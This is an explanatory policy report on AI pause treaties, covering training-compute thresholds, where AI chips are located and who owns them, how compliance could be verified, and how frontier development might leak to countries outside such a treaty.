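# Does an AI pause treaty have to be global? Membership, leakage and the role of countries with few data centres

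## The question, and what a pause treaty would restrict

A pause treaty is an international agreement that temporarily stops or caps the development of more capable frontier AI. No such treaty exists yet. Its advocates fear that developers will build superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. They usually propose starting with the United States and China, which lead in AI. So far, those two governments have agreed only to a dialogue. After their September 2026 summit, the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also settled on "super intelligence" as their word for the technology.

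Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprinted five questions that the policy writer Dean Ball put to supporters of a pause in March 2026. Ball asked who would judge whether a US–China pause had achieved its aim, and what would keep money and researchers from leaving for third countries. The last question was whether the agreement should be global, signed by every country or at least by every country that could in theory host large data centres, though Ball thought Vanuatu probably didn't need to join.

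Vanuatu is a Pacific island state of about 300,000 people. Exempting it from a pause treaty makes sense if a country matters to the pause only because of the computers it can house. Whether that is true depends on what the treaty forbids.

### Compute and training thresholds

Nearly all the proposals work by restricting compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves, and specialised chips in data centres do the arithmetic in parallel. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate by this total, because more training compute tends to produce a more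 capable model, although this is an observed pattern and not a law of nature. Some researchers would add other measures, such as the quality of the training data or the model's expected abilities, but there is no standard way to measure data quality, and abilities are hard to predict.

Chips are easier to count, and they are expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development takes thousands of chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025). All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Making such chips involves several supply chokepoints, steps that only a few firms or countries can perform. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all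 of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the fast memory. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025, but called that lead fragile, with almost $1 trillion going into data centres worldwide.

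Under a training threshold, the treaty sets a number of FLOP, and parties must forbid any training run that exceeds it or allow such runs only under licence or supervision. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to identify models with "systemic risk", but does not ban runs above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025. The four are the MIRI report, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

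| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Oversight of hardware begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

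The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. The choice of threshold affects how many countries a treaty has to reach, because far more organisations, in far more places, can manage a training run at the lowest one. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that rate, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. To reach 10^27, a hundred thousand of them would have to run for more than nine months.

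Scher and colleagues deliberately set their training limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Anyone can already download models trained with more compute than that, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Their hardware limit of 16 H100s is lower still. A cluster that size, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to that of a well-funded university laboratory, would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to reach the monitored 10^22.

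The thresholds would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so what takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about a ninth of that in two years. The trend may be much steeper. In December 2025 the same team at MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, mainly on training methods that would bring superintelligence closer. They guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. A country with no large data centre could still host a few of them, which weakens the case for ignoring Vanuatu.

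Checking compliance requires knowing where the chips are and what they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure that supervised chips are not used for anything forbidden. Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few factories make them. Inspectors would have physical access to supervised sites, where they would install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads to check whether the owner had declared them truthfully. If doubts remained, they could switch the machines off.

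Hidden sites are the weak point of a pause treaty. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents (a measure that converts any mix of AI chips into a number of H100s) draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually identify it by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

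MIRI's limit is 16 chips. For sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips, outsiders mostly depend on the host government for electricity records, airspace access and permission to go inside. For practical reasons alone, a treaty with a low threshold therefore needs the cooperation of many more governments than one with a high threshold.

### Who signs, whose chips, and where rules bind

People who argue over whether a pause must be "global" often confuse membership, coverage and enforcement. Membership refers to which states have joined the treaty (parties) and which have not (non-parties). Coverage is the share of the relevant activity or hardware that the treaty's rules reach in practice, regardless of who has signed. Enforcement concerns the places where someone can compel compliance with the rules.

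A country can have one of these without the others. The Soviet Union was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 with almost no coverage. It signed the convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, a case that R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites as a warning. A non-party can be well covered if it owns no AI chips and cannot buy any because the firms at the chokepoints all answer to governments that have joined. Taiwan would be hard to include as a member, since most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing would probably object to its signature, but no treaty could cover the world's new chips without covering TSMC's factories.

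Whether a treaty can be enforced against a country depends more on that country's power than on whether it has signed. Sanctions that would ruin a small non-party may have little effect on a large one, and nobody can easily compel the United States or China even if both are parties. Some proposals would extend enforcement to non-members. *Article I* of the model treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would oblige each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in non-party states. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, suggests in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

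These distinctions help explain an apparent contradiction between two MIRI publications. In the November 2025 report, Scher and colleagues wrote, "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." A week later, the same team's post *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* concluded that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker".

The two statements are compatible because the report's argument is about where a pause must apply, not which countries must be members. The report estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A determined coalition led by those two countries could, according to the report, bring the other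 developers in or hold their work back. The pause therefore has to apply everywhere, but some countries can sign later.

The reconciliation is incomplete. The later post from MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk, since one careless project outside the treaty could undo everyone else's restraint. It also calls it vital that countries already holding very large numbers of advanced chips join. Control over factories keeps new chips from a country outside the treaty but does little about the chips already in its data centres, which remain usable until they wear out or become obsolete. The treaty can therefore cover Vanuatu without its membership, but it more or less needs countries with large stocks of chips to join.

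### Four positions on membership

One view is that nearly every state must eventually join. Hardly anyone makes this a condition for starting a treaty, but MIRI's goal is adherence at least equal to that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined. The reasoning is that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that more countries become able to build it as training gets cheaper.

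Others think a US–China core is enough, provided that it controls the supply of chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes this view in its "Plan A", which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as a verified deal between the two countries to slow down. MIRI agrees about the order of events. Its draft begins as a bilateral agreement, which MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likens to a defensive military alliance between former rivals, a kind of pact that has never needed every country to join in order to work.

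A third camp wants a treaty to start with the middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have significant economic or technological power. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population, which they could reach without either superpower. Alex Capri comes to a similar but more pessimistic conclusion in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, arguing that the two superpowers have chosen rivalry over cooperation on safety, so it is up to Australia, Canada and countries in Europe and parts of Asia to build international safety frameworks.

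Others think that no such treaty can hold and that governments should not sign one. A week before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, the American think tank R Street welcomed dialogue but opposed binding limits, arguing that cheating would be easy and hard to detect, and that AI has no equivalent of ship tonnage, the measure used in past naval treaties. McGuire comes close to this position in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expecting Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommending narrow talks alongside maximum pressure through export controls.

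The tonnage objection is too strong, because chips and FLOP are an attempt at such a measure, and it looks workable for large, declared data centres. The objection has more force for small or hidden sites, where detection fails. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if inspectors could manage the declarations and hardware retrofits Plan A seeks, covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, the inspections would not give Washington or Beijing a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Adding more members would not obviously help, since the United States and China are the parties most able to leave and every version of the treaty eventually needs both.

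## Which countries could host a forbidden training run, now and later

Whoever signs it, a pause treaty has to reach every country where somebody could carry out a training run that it forbids. The United States and China are plainly on that list. Who else belongs there depends on a short piece of arithmetic:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips often wait for data during training, and utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would therefore take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would take 29 days, and MIRI's 16 unsupervised chips would take about five years.

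| Size of run | Chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | H100s needed to finish in a year | Price of the chips for the year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 | 79 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 10,000 | 790 | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 7,900 | $250 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 1 million | 79,000 | $2.5 billion |

The prices assume that 16 chips cost $500,000, the 2025 figure from Scher and colleagues, and leave out buildings, electricity and staff. The times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Training would be faster with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed, and slower with an inexperienced team, which would probably fall short of 40 per cent utilisation.

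A secret project can use fewer chips if it runs for longer, as the year-long column shows. With 7,900 chips, a developer could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year at a site smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can usually identify. A run of 10^24 FLOP over a year takes 79 chips, which would fit in a shipping container and cost less than many university laboratories spend on equipment.

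### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes for itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. These estimates, from October 2026, appear in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

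Epoch works mainly from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them. The American share is still rising. The United States accounted for 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but they are on average much weaker, partly because of export controls.

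An earlier count by Epoch AI, the source of the Carnegie Endowment's figure for May 2025, was based on large clusters rather than shipments. It put China's share somewhat higher, at 15 per cent, and showed marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France, which were once leaders in scientific supercomputing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the data behind the count cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, but considers the split between countries broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

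A country with a small share of the world's AI compute can still have a lot of chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies about 2 million H100-equivalents in China and, if China has a tenth of the world's compute, something like 20 million worldwide. The dates and methods behind these figures don't match exactly, so 20 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. On that estimate, a country with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would have around 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks if they could all be used in one project. A country with one twenty-thousandth of the total could carry out MIRI's forbidden run in a month.

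These numbers are also growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A country whose share stays the same will therefore move down the table, towards larger runs, even if its policy doesn't change.

Many rich countries have little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on the data-centre boom, reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one American site, the Amazon–Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. It also found no major publicly known AI sites in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. But a cluster of 1,000 chips, which draws about a megawatt, is too small to count as a major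 site, and a telephone company or a national research centre could easily own one. If the treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the possible hosts therefore probably include most rich countries and a good number of middle-income ones. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would leave only the few countries where one project could gather tens of thousands of chips.

A chip's owner and user matter as well as its location, because the company that owns it is often from another country and the developer using it may be from a third. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This share is close to the 72 per cent located in the United States only by coincidence, since the five companies also run data centres abroad and other owners keep chips in the United States.

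Frontier AI companies probably use less than half of all AI compute, though Epoch AI thinks their share may grow a great deal within a few years. The rest is used for things like answering customers' queries or running recommendation systems, but much of that hardware could also train models. Counting only the countries where frontier training happens today would therefore leave out countries that use suitable chips for other work.

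*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the AI supply chain activities of each country's firms with those that take place on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while four activities take place there. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a firm's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

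Under a pause treaty, the government hosting a data centre and the government of its owner's home country have different powers. The host government can send in inspectors or cut the electricity. The owner's government can fine the company, prosecute its managers and stop it from buying more chips. A data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American company is therefore within the treaty's reach if the United States has joined, even if Malaysia has not. A data centre that a non-party's own government has built and paid for is much harder to reach, and public data are weakest on this point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the large American cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers, but has little data on what governments and companies elsewhere own. A foreign developer can also rent chips without owning or hosting any (see the next section).

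### Who would come third

Scher and colleagues estimate that an unrestrained third developer would catch up with a paused United States and China in a couple of years, but they cite only one source and give no calculation. The estimate covers only the time needed to reach the level at which the two leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. On this estimate, after a couple of years the pause would no longer restrain the world's most advanced developer, but superintelligence might still be some way off.

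Scher and colleagues estimate that China would need about six months to catch up with the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports this by citing a measured gap of around seven months between the two countries' models. Scher and colleagues' estimate for third place is less certain, partly because they don't say which developer they mean.

Several countries are candidates. France has Mistral, probably the best-known independent developer outside the two leading countries, and Canada has Cohere. Laboratories backed by Abu Dhabi have trained their own large models. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but it belongs to an American company and would have to follow American law.

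Other countries want to host large amounts of compute but have no leading AI developer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of a since-withdrawn American chip-export rule, described Malaysia as on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026. That projection covers all data centres, many of which hold no AI chips. The paper also listed India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute.

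Which of these countries would matter depends on who has already joined. Finke assumes a treaty between China and all NATO members, which would include France, Canada, Britain and Germany from the start but leave out the United Arab Emirates, India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia, Japan, South Korea and Israel. Finke expects that every state able to host frontier development would probably sign under pressure from the others, but assumes the worse case to test whether the agreement would survive it. Of the countries left out, the United Arab Emirates looks like the strongest candidate for third place because it has its own developers, money, energy and a record of building quickly, although it has to import the chips.

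### How quickly a newcomer could build

Finke imagines a state that was well behind, has just acquired the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build a data centre to house them. Finke uses Epoch's data on construction times to estimate how long treaty members would have to react. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site, roughly the scale of a million H100s, is 12 months.

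Most newcomers would be slower, because both figures are records and the builders probably had experience, good suppliers and a grid connection. But Finke also points out that building times could shrink if the treaty's limit is low enough that a small data centre could run forbidden training. Someone who needs 1,000 chips might put them in an existing building within weeks. A country that already has commercial AI data centres would only have to change what the chips are doing.

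Power is usually the bottleneck for large sites. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres in different countries and concluded that how quickly a site can start running matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. Doubling electricity prices would cost it less. Using the rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100, a site this size would hold about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

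The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model, largely because big projects move fastest there, and Germany ranks last because its projects take longest. The order can change quickly. If India sped up its projects by a year, it would rise from fifth place to second. If war in the Middle East delayed the Emirates' projects by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth.

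This ranking shows where companies would make good returns, but a government that wanted superintelligence for strategic reasons might not care about returns. It could pay twice the normal price for power, overrule local objections, or take electricity from other users. The ranking is therefore a better guide to where companies might move under a pause than to where a determined government could build.

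Dozens of governments could afford 100,000 H100s if they thought it important enough. At the 2025 price, the chips cost about $3.1 billion, less than half a per cent of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters this year. A gigawatt site costs far more, and perhaps only the richest states and companies could afford one.

Access to chips is the tightest of the three limits. China has a large semiconductor industry and strong reasons to replace imports, but Epoch expects its main producer, Huawei, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. A large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Given China's difficulties, a country starting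 from nothing could hardly make its own chips within the couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow for catching up. It would have to use chips it already has, buy more or get them illegally, so its access would depend heavily on whether the countries at the supply chokepoints have joined the treaty.

### How the list grows as training gets cheaper

All of this describes a single moment, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *n* years the same chips can reach that level in the original time divided by *rⁿ*. The next table applies this to MIRI's 16 unsupervised chips and to a hidden site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would be little help in finding.

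| Years from now | 16 chips match today's 10^24 run, at threefold a year | The same, at sixfold | 1,000 chips match today's 10^26 run, at threefold a year | The same, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 603 days | 301 days | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 201 days | 50 days | 322 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 67 days | 8 days | 107 days | 13 days |

The 16-chip site is less worrying than the 1,000-chip one. Models above 10^24 FLOP can already be downloaded, so a small group that matched today's 10^24 run in three years' time would gain little. Matching today's 10^26 run would still take 16 chips about 18 years at the threefold rate, and a little over two years at the sixfold rate. The 1,000-chip site, with hardware costing about $31 million, could within three years repeat a run of today's 10^26 class in two weeks to three and a half months.

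The two rates come from different ways of measuring progress. The threefold figure is close to the result of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared models released between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months (more than fivefold to under twofold a year). The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues (December 2025), which put the results of many tests on a single scale. Test scores reflect improvements that text prediction misses, such as training a model to reason step by step, so it isn't surprising that the second rate is higher.

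If MIRI's 60-fold estimate held, after one year 16 chips would match today's 10^24 run in 30 days, and after three years in 12 minutes. The estimate doesn't support extrapolating that far, because it measures how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed for abilities that somebody else has already reached. Some of that progress probably comes from copying the leaders, for instance by training small models on the answers of large ones, and a pause would leave fewer new models to copy.

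Falling compute requirements also give a patient developer a reason to wait. If the required compute falls threefold a year, a developer with a fixed set of chips and a deadline five years away does best to wait about four years and train for the last 11 months. Better methods would make that run worth about 16 times as much as one that started now and lasted all five years. (The best length is one year divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, or 0.91 years for a factor of three.) Inspectors who find a stock of idle chips early in a pause therefore can't conclude that the owner has no plans for them.

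The small-scale figures in the table may be too pessimistic, because many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient, and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Sixteen chips perform less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 67 days. If much of the threefold yearly gain appears only in bigger runs, they would need considerably longer than that to match today's run of 10^24 FLOP. Davidson addresses a different question, whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, and thinks scale dependence makes little difference there because companies probably measure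 algorithmic progress every few months.

The rates might also fall during a pause, because a treaty that limits compute would limit researchers' ability to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour (human or AI) to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if a treaty cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its former speed. The threefold yearly gain would become roughly 1.5-fold, and a tenfold drop in the compute needed for a given ability would take almost six years instead of about two. If the treaty also cut research labour to a tenth, progress would slow to about 10 per cent of its former speed.

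These exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has observed what happens to the field after a tenfold cut in compute. The model also covers only a developer that obeys the treaty. If countries outside the treaty keep their research compute, progress there continues, and the results may reach everyone else through publications or people changing jobs. Countries that host research clusters can therefore affect the length of a pause even if they could never host a frontier training run.

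### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. He was replying, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), to an OpenAI proposal about how companies might slow themselves down. A Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

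This makes the higher thresholds look weak. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set their bans at 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times what most of these models needed. Their licensing rules might still catch many of the runs, but the bans would not have stopped them. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for frontier models. Anthropic has been asking since June for a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

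It also lengthens the list of possible hosts. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 7,900 H100s for a year, and one of 3 × 10^25 needs fewer than 2,400. A day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post, *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails sooner if much smaller clusters are big enough. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than the AI Futures Project had supposed, so the pause could not last as long.

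Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then would bring this down to 10^26. The next generation might need 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, but his distinction is fair. The relevant figure for a treaty is the compute needed to reach dangerous abilities, which the average Claude model may not have. If the dangerous models are the largest, fewer countries could train one.

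A second objection is that the final run uses much less compute than the project needs as a whole. Before a big run, a developer tests many training recipes on a smaller scale, and some fail. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch as saying that the companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues there that these experiments are essential before a long and costly run. Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also use it to produce artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of compute between such uses as one of three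 things Anthropic wants the public to be able to track.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project uses ten times as much compute on experiments and other preparation as on its final run. A project with a final run of 10^25 FLOP would then keep 10,000 chips busy for more than ten months, compared with one month for the run alone. This would rule out many of the countries that seem capable of the final run alone. It is also a reason to limit how many chips a project may have, as MIRI's 16-chip rule does, because a limit on single training runs doesn't cover the experiments.

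The objection is weaker for imitators. A newcomer trying to match existing models can read published methods, hire experienced people, and start from a model someone else has trained. Reinforcement learning can then add a lot of ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but 机器之心 reports that their scores on the company's index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5. A treaty that counted only new training compute, and not what had gone into the starting model, would miss most of what such a project was using.

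Going beyond the existing models is harder, because no one has yet worked out how to do it and the newcomer would have to run the failed experiments itself. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for the next developer covers only imitating existing models. To go further, a third country would probably need a large research cluster for several years, which narrows the list again to countries that can power tens of thousands of chips and replace them as they wear out. If Plan A's rule on publishing advances were in force, though, that country would get part of the research without having to do it itself.

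## How AI development could move to countries outside the treaty

A pause treaty makes some work illegal in the countries that join, and part of that work may then move to countries that haven't joined. Economists who study climate policy measure this kind of displacement with a leakage rate, and the same measure works for AI:

leakage rate = increase in the restricted activity in non-parties ÷ reduction in the parties

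Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the treaty. Suppose that without one, developers in the parties would use 4 million H100-equivalents for frontier development next year, and developers in non-parties would use 200,000. The treaty cuts the first number to zero, and the second rises to 360,000. Use in non-parties therefore increases by 160,000, so the leakage rate is 160,000 divided by 4 million, or 4 per cent.

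The other 200,000 chips outside are not leakage, because the non-parties would have used them anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison wrongly counts some of them as leakage. If non-parties used only 80,000 chips in the year before the treaty, their use has grown by 280,000, and the leakage rate appears to be 7 per cent. The distinction also matters in practice, because the parties' own laws mostly reach the investors, companies and researchers who relocate work, but not a non-party government's own programme.

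A climate treaty with a leakage rate of 4 per cent would keep 96 per cent of its benefit. The same rate would be more worrying for a pause, because 360,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. Leakage could also be negative, because developers outside the leading countries learn a lot from the leaders' papers and models, and might slow down if a pause cut off that supply. MIRI lists many ways in which non-parties could undermine its proposed agreement, but does not quantify them.

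### Money and data centres

An investor can promise money to a foreign laboratory in an afternoon, but the money does little for frontier development until it has paid for a working data centre, which takes at least several months.

Plans in the Persian Gulf show how much computing power a willing host country could take in. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes these plans as they stood in October 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is reportedly paying for a campus called Stargate UAE. Its first phase, due to start operating in 2026, would draw one gigawatt and hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so together they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. As of October 2025, Washington had not yet authorised the chip exports for Stargate. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned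 to start with 18,000 GB300 chips and wants to handle 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

None of this is leakage, because there was no treaty to cause it. The Gulf governments wanted an AI industry, and American companies wanted customers and capital. But a pause would leave American companies with a lot of money to invest elsewhere. One per cent of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on compute this year would buy about 210,000 H100s at the 2025 price, if the buyers were allowed to have them and someone else paid for the buildings.

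Whole companies can also relocate. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks), moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks (荣智慧, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*), about half a year after the staff had left. Beijing prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off.

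Governments can forbid their own investors to fund AI development in countries outside the treaty. The United States already does this on a small scale. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, including in companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could extend the ban to every non-party. This would hinder a start-up that depends on venture capital more than it would hinder Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, which have plenty of their own money.

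### Chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the closest thing so far to a worldwide limit on AI chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how it sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no limits, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all. Each country in the large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A company in one of these countries could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. American cloud providers with trusted status could exceed the national caps, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

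The rule was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and it would have been far too loose for a pause. The 1,700 chips exempt from licensing could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days, and a country's allocation of 50,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. Governments outside the favoured group, including those of India and Israel, still complained about the rule. In May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

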